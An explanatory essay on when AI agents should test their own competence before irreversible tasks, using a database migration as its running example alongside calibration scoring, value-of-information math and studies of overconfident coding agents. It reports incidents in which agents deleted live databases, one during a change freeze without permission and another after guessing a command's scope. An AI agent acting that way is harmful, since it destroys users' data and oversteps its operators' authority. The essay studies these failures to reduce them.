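# When AI agents should test their own competence before high-stakes tasks

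## What does it mean for an agent to test its own competence?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools to run commands, edit files and call other programs, whereas a chatbot only answers in text. Some of these actions are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo their effects without unreasonable expense or difficulty. Before taking such an action, an agent can spend a little effort finding out how likely it is to succeed.

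Suppose a company asks an agent to migrate its live customer database, which means moving every record into tables with a new structure while customers keep using the service. The agent could start immediately, or it could first state its odds of success (say, 80%), migrate ten records and check them, or run the whole migration on a copy of the database. These last three options are self-tests, steps that take little effort and give the agent evidence about its own chance of success. The agent does them before it commits, meaning before it takes an action or starts a task whose failure would be damaging or impossible to undo.

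Suppose an agent is about to migrate a customer database to new tables. It could first estimate its odds of success, which is a success forecast. A forecast takes seconds of computation and changes nothing in the database, but it provides the least evidence of the three tests described here, because unless the agent has looked at something new, the estimate can only reflect the model's training and instructions. The agent could also migrate ten records as a pilot attempt, which is a real try at a small, reversible or similar piece of the task with an outcome that someone can check. The pilot uses the real server and settings, so success is solid evidence about those ten records, but a later record might contain a character that the new tables reject. A failed pilot would also affect ten real customers. Finally, the agent could run the migration on a copy of the database. This is a rehearsal,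 which can also take place in a simulation or a sandbox (a sealed-off environment). A rehearsal can cover every record and the full running time, but it takes storage and hours of work, and it creates a second place from which customer data could leak. It also shows only how the migration goes on the copy, where no customer is placing an order partway through.

A pilot or rehearsal is only as reliable as the check at its end. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes one way to build in that check. In version 8 of the database tool Prisma, each migration step includes a query to run before it and another to run after it. For a step that adds a phone-number column, the first query confirms that the column is missing and the second confirms that it exists. Without a check like this, an agent that glances at ten migrated records and decides they look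 fine has mostly made another prediction about its own performance.

Self-tests can themselves do damage. Older versions of Prisma planned a migration by replaying all earlier ones in a disposable "shadow" database. Madden explains that the tool wiped this database at the start of every run without asking. In July 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave Prisma the address of a live database as the shadow database's address, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables, according to the AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page. The project was personal, and its developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026), says the whole episode took ten minutes and lists users, reviews and nearly 130 catalogue entries among the losses. The agent caused this damage while planning the migration,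 before it had started the task itself, because nothing kept the practice database separate from the real one.

### Feasibility, ability, progress and permission

"Will the migration work?" runs together several questions, and a single percentage can hide which of them it answers.

A task is feasible if it can be done at all with the resources available. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, treat feasibility as a property of the task alone, whereas success also depends on the agent. In one of their examples, an agent is asked to recover eleven records when only five ever existed, so even a better agent would fail. Similarly, the migration would be infeasible if the new tables required a date of birth that the company never collected. Chen and colleagues also build tasks they call traps, where the obstacle becomes apparent only after the agent has started reading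 the environment. A ten-record pilot might reveal such an obstacle, but a forecast based on the request alone cannot account for it.

Ability is whether this agent, with its particular model and tools, can do a task that is feasible. Progress is whether the current attempt is going well. An agent that has the ability can still fail, because language models choose their outputs partly at random, so the same agent can run the same migration twice and fail once. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, points out that an agent's confidence during a task can be higher on successes for three unrelated reasons: the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the attempt is nearly over. In simulated household chores, text games and online shopping, a predictor that saw only the step number and the length of the output ranked steps from successful attempts above steps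 from failed ones about 79% to 86% of the time. An agent could therefore appear to recognize its own successes even if its confidence only tracked how long the attempt had run. To separate these explanations, Hathidara restricts the comparisons. Comparing average confidence across different tasks tests whether the agent can tell hard tasks from easy ones, and comparing attempts at the same task, at the same step, tests whether it can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

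Self-tests can provide evidence about feasibility, ability and progress, but even a 99% forecast of success is not evidence that an agent has permission to act. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent built by the software company Replit deleted a live company database, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. The agent was evidently able to delete the database, but it did not have permission. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) call this kind of situation an authority gap, where the next step makes a binding commitment or a high-impact change that nobody has explicitly approved. They recommend that the agent state what it is about to change and ask for approval.

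### Wrong answers and wrong actions

If a chatbot gives bad advice about a migration, the user can notice the mistake and discard the text, but an agent's mistake persists outside the conversation. *Revisable by Design* (2026) formalizes this difference by splitting an agent's state into two parts. The first is the agent's accumulated context and beliefs, which the paper treats as always recoverable because one can cut the text back to an earlier point. The second is changes to the outside world, which can be undone only partly or not at all.

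The order of actions also matters. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that an early irreversible action limits which corrections remain available later, so the harm it can cause includes everything that follows from it. Suppose the agent deletes the old phone-number column at step three and discovers at step nine that the conversion corrupted every foreign number. It now knows exactly what it did wrong, but that knowledge is nearly useless because the original numbers are gone.

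Keeping backups does not guarantee that a company can undo an agent's action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. A live customer database fails the last condition within minutes, and restoring last night's copy also erases this morning's orders. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this effect in a small test database. Undoing an agent's new table made the database look just as it had before, but destroyed a row that another user had since added.

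In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage lasted 30 hours. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that when the founder asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed at the scope of its command without checking. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but checking a command's scope is among the easiest self-tests an agent can run.

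### How to score a forecast

Forecasts are the easiest self-test to score because each is a number that can be compared with an outcome. For example, two agents might attempt the same ten migrations and succeed at the same four. Agent A forecasts an 80% chance of success for every migration, while Agent B forecasts 90% for five and 70% for the other five. The "rescaled" columns replace each forecast with the share of migrations that succeeded among those to which the agent gave that forecast.

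| Task | Outcome | A | A, rescaled | B | B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 80% | 40% | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | success | 80% | 40% | 90% | 60% |
| 3 | failure | 80% | 40% | 90% | 60% |
| 4 | success | 80% | 40% | 90% | 60% |
| 5 | failure | 80% | 40% | 90% | 60% |
| 6 | failure | 80% | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| 7 | success | 80% | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| 8 | failure | 80% | 40% | 70% | 20% |
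| 9 | failure | 80% | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| 10 | failure | 80% | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| Expected calibration error | | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Brier score | | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it succeeds, so it should succeed at 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance. Expected calibration error measures how far an agent falls short of this. It groups the forecasts into bins and averages the gap between the mean forecast and the success rate in each bin, weighted by the number of tasks in the bin. Agent B's forecasts are 30 points too high in its upper bin and 50 points too high in its lower bin, which averages to 40, the same error as Agent A's. The two agents are also equally overconfident overall, since each has a mean forecast of 80% and a success rate of 40%.

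Discrimination is the ability to give higher forecasts to the tasks that will succeed. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. Agent B gives the success the higher forecast in 12 pairs, the same forecast in 10 and the lower forecast in 2, so its AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. Agent A ties in all 24 pairs and scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Conventions vary, which matters when comparing published figures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for agents that gives ties no credit, so Agent A would score 0 if the formula were applied literally. The paper also subtracts calibration error and Brier score from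 1, so that higher is better.

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, and lower is better. It rewards candour. If the true chance of success is $p$ and the agent states $c$, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (c-p)^2,$$

which is smallest when $c = p$. It also mixes calibration with discrimination, and a decomposition due to Murphy, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses to grade human judgements, separates them again:

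$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} + \text{reliability} - \text{resolution}.$$

Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate, and here it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for both agents. Reliability is the squared calibration gap averaged over tasks, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the success rates in the bins spread around the overall rate. The three terms combine as 0.24 + 0.16 − 0 for Agent A and 0.24 + 0.17 − 0.04 for Agent B. Rescaling reduces the reliability term to zero and leaves resolution unchanged.

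Suppose the company wants a migration to go ahead only if its chance of success is above 50%. (The right threshold depends on the stakes.) Using its original estimates, Agent A attempts all ten migrations and fails six. After rescaling, it gives each migration a 40% chance and declines them all. That figure matches its overall success rate but doesn't help identify the four migrations that would have worked. The rescaled Agent B attempts five, succeeds at three, and declines one that it could have done.

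The table slightly overstates the benefit of rescaling, because it corrects the forecasts using the outcomes of the same ten tasks. In practice one fits the correction on some tasks and applies it to others. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), a study of agents that assess their own performance in physical tasks, turns each stated confidence $q$ into $\sigma(a\,\mathrm{logit}(q)+b)$ with $a \ge 0$. This smooth curve can stretch, squeeze or shift the numbers but never puts a lower forecast above a higher one, so it cannot improve discrimination. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, applied a correction of the same type to OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, whose forecasts about finished coding work were far too high. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC of those forecasts was 0.58, not much better than Agent A's, and this kind of rescaling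 would not raise it.

### From knowing an answer to finishing a task

The idea of asking a language model for its odds of answering correctly predates agents. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, introduced P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict, from the question alone, what share of them were correct. The prediction changed when the model was given relevant information. For example, P(IK) for an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question.

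"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also tested whether P(IK) only tracks how hard a question is for any model. It compared two models of the same size and design, trained on different text, on the questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it could answer and 0.408 on those only Model B could answer. Model B averaged 0.477 on the questions only it could answer and 0.409 on those only Model A could. These gaps show some self-knowledge, but perfect self-knowledge would have made them much larger. A good sense of difficulty may be enough for an agent to decide whether to run a migration, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a different agent should run it.

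P(IK) remains in use for questions with a known answer; *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) estimates it from 20 sampled answers per question. Kaddour and colleagues extended it to agents as P(IS), the probability that "I succeed":

$$P(\mathrm{IS}) = P(\text{an agent built on model } M \text{ succeeds at task } t \mid \mathcal{I}),$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is whatever information is available when the forecast is made. The extension is harder than the notation makes it look. Thirty answers to a trivia question cost next to nothing, whereas repeated sampling becomes prohibitively expensive over long tasks, as Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, note, and nobody can migrate the same live database thirty times. On the other side of the ledger, Oh and colleagues stress that an agent can ask a question or query a database and so reduce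 its uncertainty before acting. The older methods assumed that no new information arrives after the prompt.

The contents of $\mathcal{I}$ depend on when the forecast is made. In the coding experiments of Kaddour and colleagues, the forecaster could read the task and the existing code before an attempt but could not run or change anything. During the attempt, it saw the work so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch, the proposed change to the code. Forecasts made midway vary in reliability. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, confidence separated an agent's correct self-assessments from its mistaken ones with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.93, depending on the model and the stage. For every model, confidence was a poorer guide to the correctness of judgements about what a single step had changed than of judgements about how far the task had progressed.

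For an irreversible task, it matters whether an agent tests its competence before or after it commits to the action. A patch sits in a sandbox until someone accepts it, so a forecast about the finished patch can still prevent a mistake. A live migration takes effect as it runs. If the agent has doubts halfway through, it can stop, but the company is left with a half-migrated database. If the doubts come at the end, the company can only start repairs. A rehearsal lets the agent inspect a complete run before it touches any live records.

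## When is a self-test worth its cost?

A self-test takes time and computation and sometimes does a little damage, so an agent should run one only if the result could change its decision and the benefit of a better decision would outweigh these drawbacks. To judge this, the agent first needs to know how likely success must be before it should commit to the task.

### The commitment threshold

Let $G$ be the gain if the task succeeds and $L$ the loss if it fails, and let declining the task pay 0. An agent that commits with a chance $p$ of success can expect a payoff of

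$$pG-(1-p)L,$$

which is above zero only when

$$p>\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

The fraction on the right is the commitment threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. If a failed migration would cost the company as much as a successful one would earn, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 90% if failure would cost nine times as much, and to 99% if 99 times as much. An agent with a 95% chance of success should therefore commit when the ratio is nine and decline when it is 99.

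In practice, the value of declining is rarely exactly 0. If it is $D$, the threshold becomes $(L+D)/(G+L)$. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, the threshold is 90% when $D=0$. If the old database is about to run out of space, and leaving it alone would leave the company worse off by 3, then $D=-3$ and the threshold falls to 60%. If an engineer could do the migration instead, at a net benefit of 0.5, the threshold rises to 95%. Rules for when an agent should decline or hand over a task are based on this comparison, but the rest of this section assumes that declining has a value of 0.

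### Why free evidence is worth having

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966) worked out how to put a price on evidence. The value of information is the gain in expected payoff from being able to see a test result before deciding. If a test has possible results $e_1, e_2, \ldots$ and the agent chooses among acts $a$ with payoff $U(a)$, then

$$\text{VOI}=\sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_a E[U(a)\mid e_k]\;-\;\max_a E[U(a)].$$

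The sum is the agent's expected payoff if it sees the test result before picking its best act, and the last term is its expected payoff if it has to pick now. The formula leaves out the payoff the agent loses by running the test, so the test is worth running if its value of information is greater than that loss.

The value of information is never negative. I. J. Good, a British statistician, published a three-page proof of this in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions of the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

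Let $H_1, H_2, \ldots$ be the ways the world might be (for example, "this agent is good at migrations" and "this agent is bad at them"), and let $u_{ij}$ be the payoff of act $j$ if $H_i$ is true. Write

$$f(j,k)=\sum_i P(H_i)\,P(e_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

for the part of act $j$'s expected payoff that comes from the cases where the test gives result $k$. An agent that skips the test has to choose one act for all of these cases, so it can expect $\max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$. An agent that runs the test can choose a different act for each result, so it can expect $\sum_k \max_j f(j,k)$. The second amount is at least as large as the first, because an agent that picks the best act for every result separately does at least as well on each of them as an agent with one act for all. The two are equal only if a single act is best whatever the result.

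*Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, sets out the proof's conditions. The test must use no money, time or other resources, and the agent must lose no opportunities by running it. Running the test must not affect anything that the task's success depends on. The agent must choose the option with the highest expected payoff and update its beliefs on the result by the rules of probability. The Prisma incident broke the condition about side effects, because the planning step wiped the database that the agent was planning to change. An agent that runs a pilot, sees it fail and carries on regardless breaks the condition about updating and gains nothing from the test.

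In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the unqualified conclusion clearly false. Ahmed and Salow give a counterexample in which looking is free and harmless. An unmarked clock has one hand, which points in one of 60 directions, and an observer can tell where it points only to within one step either way. The observer can buy a bet on "odd" or a bet on "even". Each costs 60 cents and pays a dollar, so without looking it is best to buy neither. If the observer looks when the hand is at 53, the evidence leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so "even" looks like a good bet at 67%, but it loses because 53 is odd. The same thing happens at every position, so an observer who looks first is certain to lose 60 cents.

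The example is contentious because it assumes that people can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is, and that the observer gives all three positions equal weight. Ahmed and Salow's positive advice is easier to accept. They say that looking first is rational when it makes the act depend on the answer to a question. This gives an agent a reason to decide before a pilot what will count as a pass and what it will do if it passes or fails.

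### A worked example

Suppose that a successful migration gains 1 and a failed one loses 9, so the threshold is 0.9. The agent doesn't know how good it is at this kind of migration. With probability 0.7 it is competent and succeeds 98% of the time. Otherwise it is weak and succeeds 50% of the time. Its overall chance of success is

$$0.7\times0.98+0.3\times0.5=0.836.$$

If it commits without a test it can expect $0.836-0.164\times9=-0.64$, so it should decline and get 0.

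It is useful to split this figure by type. A competent agent that commits can expect $0.98-0.02\times9=0.8$, and a weak one can expect $0.5-0.5\times9=-4$. If the agent could find out for certain which type it was, it would commit when competent and decline when weak, and could expect $0.7\times0.8=0.56$. No number of pilots can be worth more than this, because pilots are evidence only about the agent's type. (A rehearsal good enough to foretell whether this particular migration will succeed could be worth more, up to 0.836.)

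Suppose the agent runs pilot attempts that each succeed with the same probability as the real task. It passes the first with probability 0.836. After a pass, the probability that it is competent rises from 0.7 to $0.686/0.836=0.82$, and its chance of success rises to 0.894. That is still below 0.9, so the agent declines. It also declines after a failure, so one pilot attempt cannot change the decision and has zero value.

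With two pilots, the agent passes both with probability $0.7\times0.98^2+0.3\times0.5^2=0.747$. Its chance of success is then 0.932, and it commits. The value of the two pilots together is

$$0.7\times0.98^2\times0.8-0.3\times0.5^2\times4=0.24.$$

The table continues the calculation. In every row the agent commits only if it passes all its pilots and its chance of success is then above 0.9.

| Pilots | Chance of passing all | Chance of success after passing all | Value of information | Value minus a price of 0.1 per pilot |
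|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.836 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.836 | 0.894 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.747 | 0.932 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.954 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.664 | 0.966 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.642 | 0.973 | 0.47 | −0.03 |
| Type known for certain | | | 0.56 | |

So one pilot can be useless even when two or three would be useful. A competent agent gains 0.8 by committing and a weak one loses 4, so the agent should commit only if the odds that it is competent are at least 5 to 1. They start at 7 to 3, or 2.3 to 1. Each pass multiplies them by 0.98/0.5, or 1.96. One pass raises them to 4.6, which is still too low to commit, and a second raises them to 9.0. A failure divides them by 25.

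The agent can do better than the table shows by running its pilots one at a time and stopping at the first failure. After a failed first pilot, the probability that it is competent is under 9%. Even knowing for certain whether it is competent would then gain it only 0.07, less than it would lose by running another pilot. If it plans for up to three pilots this way, it runs 2.6 on average and nets 0.12.

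An agent that judges each test separately would miss this. It would decline the next pilot, which costs 0.1 and is worth 0 on its own. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves that whenever this one-step policy runs another test, the best possible policy does too. But the one-step policy tends to stop too early, because it often takes more than one result to change a decision. *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (Shimony, 2009) similarly finds that one-step estimates can badly understate the value of measurements that can be repeated. The true value of starting to test lies between the one-step value and the value of perfect information (*Learning to select computations*, 2017). For the migrating agent, that range is 0 to 0.56, which is too wide to show whether testing is worth a cost of 0.1 per pilot, so the agent has to work out the value of two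 or three pilots as a batch.

Economists have described this pattern more generally, beginning with Radner and Stiglitz (1984), who argued that the first small amount of information can have zero marginal value. Chade and Schlee (2000), in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, infer that such information, if it has any value at all, must show increasing returns over some range. How common this is depends on how one measures the amount of information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, finds that returns always diminish under one natural measure but almost never diminish over the whole range under another. An agent gets its information in whole pilots, and in this example successive pilots add 0, 0.24, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.03.

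Hay and colleagues show that the best policy runs, on average, no more tests than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a test, which here is 0.56/0.1, or 5.6. Individual cases can exceed this limit. They describe a problem in which an agent with mixed results should keep testing, and the total cost could end up exceeding the value of the whole decision, even though each test was worth running at the time. How many passes it takes to show that an agent is reliable is a separate statistical problem.

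### How overconfidence hides the value of a test

So far the agent has had accurate beliefs about itself. Now suppose it believes it is competent with probability 0.95, when the true probability is still 0.7. It then estimates its chance of success at 0.956, well above the threshold, and expects to gain 0.56 by committing immediately.

In its own estimation, a pilot could help only by failing, which would lead it to decline. It expects this to happen 4.4% of the time, and values the pilot at

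$$0.05\times0.5\times4-0.95\times0.02\times0.8=0.085.$$

If running a pilot reduces the payoff by 0.1, the agent doesn't run it. Two pilots look no better to the agent, because it values the pair at 0.12 and expects them to reduce the payoff by nearly 0.2. It therefore commits to the task without testing itself, and its true expected payoff is −0.64.

One pilot would be worth a lot to this agent and nothing to the accurate one, which would decline the task anyway. A weak agent fails a pilot half the time, and after a failure even this agent would decline. Under the true probabilities, one pilot would cut its expected loss from 0.64 to 0.05, not counting what it takes to run the pilot. That reduction of 0.59 is about seven times the agent's own estimate of the pilot's value.

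So an overconfident agent undervalues the test that would reveal its overconfidence. Good's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it compares expected payoffs calculated from the agent's own probabilities. It does suggest a remedy, though, because the agent still gives the pilot a positive value and would run one if doing so reduced its payoff by less than 0.085. Whoever deploys the agent could make that reduction smaller, for instance by keeping a sandbox ready, or could require the pilot.

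Underconfidence causes the opposite mistake. If the agent believed it had a 0.1 probability of being competent, it would value perfect knowledge of its type at only 0.08. It would decline the task without testing itself and miss out on the plan worth 0.12.

The trap is realistic, because the coding agents in Kaddour and colleagues' experiments greatly overestimated their finished work. Researchers can directly measure whether agents judge sensibly when evidence is worth gathering, as in experiments based on the "Pandora's Box" problem, where an agent pays to open boxes before it chooses one.

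### The option value of waiting

The threshold rule compares committing with declining. Often an agent can also wait, and waiting may be better than committing immediately even when the agent is above the threshold.

Economists came to this question through conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, considered irreversible developments such as building on wild land. A government that preserves the land can still build next year if the land turns out to have little value as wilderness, but once it has built, it can't act on a later discovery that the land was valuable. Preservation therefore has an extra value, called quasi-option value. An OECD text on cost-benefit analysis defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision, and lists three conditions for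 it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The argument holds even if the government is not averse to risk.

Take an agent that is competent with probability 0.9, and is right about this. Its chance of success is 0.932, so it is above the threshold and can expect 0.32 by committing today. Suppose that an overnight rehearsal would show for certain which type it is. It could then expect $0.9\times0.8=0.72$, minus whatever the delay costs. If the delay costs 0.15, the agent has these choices:

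| Choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Commit today | 0.32 |
| Wait, rehearse, then decide | 0.57 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then commit | 0.17 |

The agent should wait, although committing today would have been a good bet.

The literature contains two option values that are easy to confuse. One is quasi-option value, which Arrow and Fisher identified, and the other comes from Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book on investment. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how the two are related, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) states the relation precisely. Quasi-option value is the value of learning to an agent that has already decided to wait, which here is $0.57-0.17=0.40$. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net value of waiting when the agent will learn something, which is $0.57-0.32=0.25$.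 An agent choosing between acting today and waiting until tomorrow needs the second figure, because the first ignores what the agent loses by delaying.

Waiting has no such value if the agent learns nothing in the meantime. A language model doesn't get better at migrations just by waiting, so an agent that delays the job without rehearsing it or gathering evidence gets 0.17 instead of 0.32. Waiting also has no such value if the agent can learn only by committing, as when the risk lies in how the new tables will perform under live customer traffic. Waiting can also do irreversible harm. If attackers are copying records through a hole that the migration would close, migrating tomorrow won't recover the records they copy today, so the argument for keeping options open counts against waiting as well as against migrating.

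The standard results also assume an all-or-nothing choice. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that some of them need changing when the decision-maker can develop any fraction of the land. Many agents' tasks can also be done in parts. For example, a company may be able to migrate 1% of its customers and learn from the result before migrating 10%, then the rest.

### When testing is pointless

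Further computation is useless if it cannot change the choice or if the time it takes outweighs the gain, according to *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter by the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. Both conditions apply to self-tests.

Tests make no difference, however many the agent runs, if every possible result leads to the same act. In the worked example, if failure loses less than success gains, the threshold is below 50% and even a weak agent should commit. If failure loses more than 49 times what success gains, the threshold is above 98% and even a competent agent should decline. Greater danger therefore doesn't always call for more self-testing. Past a certain point, no evidence about the agent's ability could justify going ahead, and the company would do better to reduce the loss, say by taking a full backup, or to find a better agent.

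If an action is easy to undo, an agent has little reason to practise it first. $L$ is then just the time and effort of undoing it. If $L$ is 0.1 and the gain is 1, the threshold is 9%, and the agent can find out whether the action works by taking it. This holds only if the undo works, and restoring a backup may not be enough for a live database.

Delaying a task to run a test can also do more harm than the error the test would prevent. An agent can check for this by comparing the harm from delay with the most it could gain from any test. If it would otherwise commit, it can gain at most $(1-p)L$, by preventing every failure. If it would otherwise decline, it can gain at most $pG$, by catching every success. For an agent that would commit with a 95% chance of success and a possible loss of 9, the maximum gain is 0.45. If the server loses orders worth 0.5 during a rehearsal, the agent should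 skip the rehearsal and commit. The maximum gain is highest when $p$ is at the commitment threshold, so a test can help most when the agent is close to undecided.

Testing may also not be worthwhile for an agent that knows very little about itself. Suppose the migrating agent has no record and considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. It would need nine passes in a row to raise its estimate above a 90% threshold, and it would rarely get them. Even learning its exact success rate would be worth only 0.05, so at 0.1 per pilot it should decline the task without running any. The agent in the worked example had a reason to test because it already knew it was probably good at the task.

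### Deciding whether to deliberate

These calculations take effort too. An agent that works out how many pilots to run might ask whether working that out is worth the effort, and then whether asking was. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes this regress as a series of decision problems. In the first, the options are acts, such as migrating or declining. The second adds ways of deciding between the acts, the third adds ways of choosing how to decide, and the series has no obvious end. If an agent had to solve every problem in the series before it acted rationally, it would never act. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose decision theory Good's proof relies on, suspected as early as 1954 that any formal treatment of the effort of thinking would run into this regress.

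Rational metareasoning treats each step of computation as an action whose benefit should be weighed against the resources it uses. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald avoided the regress by having their program value each step of its search as if that step were the last, a crude shortcut that takes very little computation. They showed that this assumption is untenable in general, but their program still soundly beat alpha-beta search, the standard method, at the board game Othello while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs judged positions in the same way. Hay and colleagues later got a similar result in Go on a small board. Their program stopped simulating games when a rough upper limit on the value of one more simulation fell below a fixed threshold, and it won up to 64% of its games against the usual method.

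These programs show that an agent can benefit from imperfect reasoning about its own thinking, but they don't show when it should stop. Russell and Subramanian offer a more principled answer in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They concede that deciding how best to deliberate is often harder than the original problem, so an agent that did this afresh for every decision would usually do worse. They propose judging the agent's program instead of its individual deliberations. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better across the situations the agent will face. A designer can spend a week working out a rule such as "run up to three pilots and stop at the first failure", and the agent can then apply it to thousands of migrations without deliberating about whether to follow it.

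Thorstad's solution is to treat how to act, how to decide and how to choose a way of deciding as separate problems, each of which can have a sensible answer even if the agent hasn't solved the others. For the higher-level problems, the sensible answer is usually to do nothing, because the effort of deliberating rises quickly while the benefits shrink. This seems right for self-tests. Deciding whether to run a pilot may be worth a few seconds of computation when a database is at stake, but deciding how to make that decision is rarely worth any.

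However, a fixed rule suits only the tasks its designer had in mind. The three-pilot rule is based on a loss of 9, a price of 0.1 and a 70% chance of competence. If the loss were 60, the same rule would let an agent commit after three passes when it should always decline. Russell and Wefald's shortcut would also be a poor rule here, because an agent that treated every pilot as its last would never run the first one. But a designer can take the 70% from the agent's record on past migrations, and the rule then works even if the agent believes the figure is 95%.

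## How accurate are agents when asked whether they will succeed?

An overconfident agent undervalues self-tests. In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues measured this overconfidence. They randomly chose 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of changes to real software projects in which the average solution alters 107 lines of code across about four files. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. Separate runs of each model, which had not done the work themselves, estimated its chance of success.

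| Model and success rate | Forecast | Mean forecast | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before the work | 70% | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| | Reviewing the patch | 73% | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| | Looking for bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before the work | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | Reviewing the patch | 77% | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| | Looking for bugs | 62% | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before the work | 64% | 0.64 | 0.34 |
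| | Reviewing the patch | 61% | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| | Looking for bugs | 47% | 0.64 | 0.26 |

All three models predicted success rates two to four times their actual rates. Using each model's overall success rate as the prediction for every task would have given Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.20 for Claude Opus 4.5, and every score in the table is worse than that. An operator with a record of an agent's results on similar tasks would do better to use that record than to ask the agent.

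Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before the work were so close to 100% that they were hardly any use for telling easy tasks from hard ones. If these tasks had carried the stakes of the database migration, with a gain of 1 for success and a loss of 9 for failure, an agent with a 99% forecast would have committed every time, for a true expected payoff of 0.22 − 0.78 × 9 = −6.8 per task. It would also have turned down a perfect test that reduced its payoff by 0.1, because it would have expected the test to prevent an average loss of at most 0.01 × 9 = 0.09.

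The agents' mistakes were mostly overconfident. Across all models and stages, 62% of the forecasts for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the forecasts for successful attempts put it below 30%.

For all three models, the AUROC was higher before the work, when the agent had read only the request and the existing code, than in the ordinary review of the finished patch. The differences are between 0.02 and 0.09, and none is statistically significant. With so few successes, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 before the work runs from 0.49, which is about chance, to 0.78. So the study doesn't establish that agents forecast better before they see a patch, but it gives operators no reason to wait for the patch in the hope of a better forecast.

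Asking a second model wouldn't have helped much either. Before the work began, all three models' estimates of the chance of success were on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

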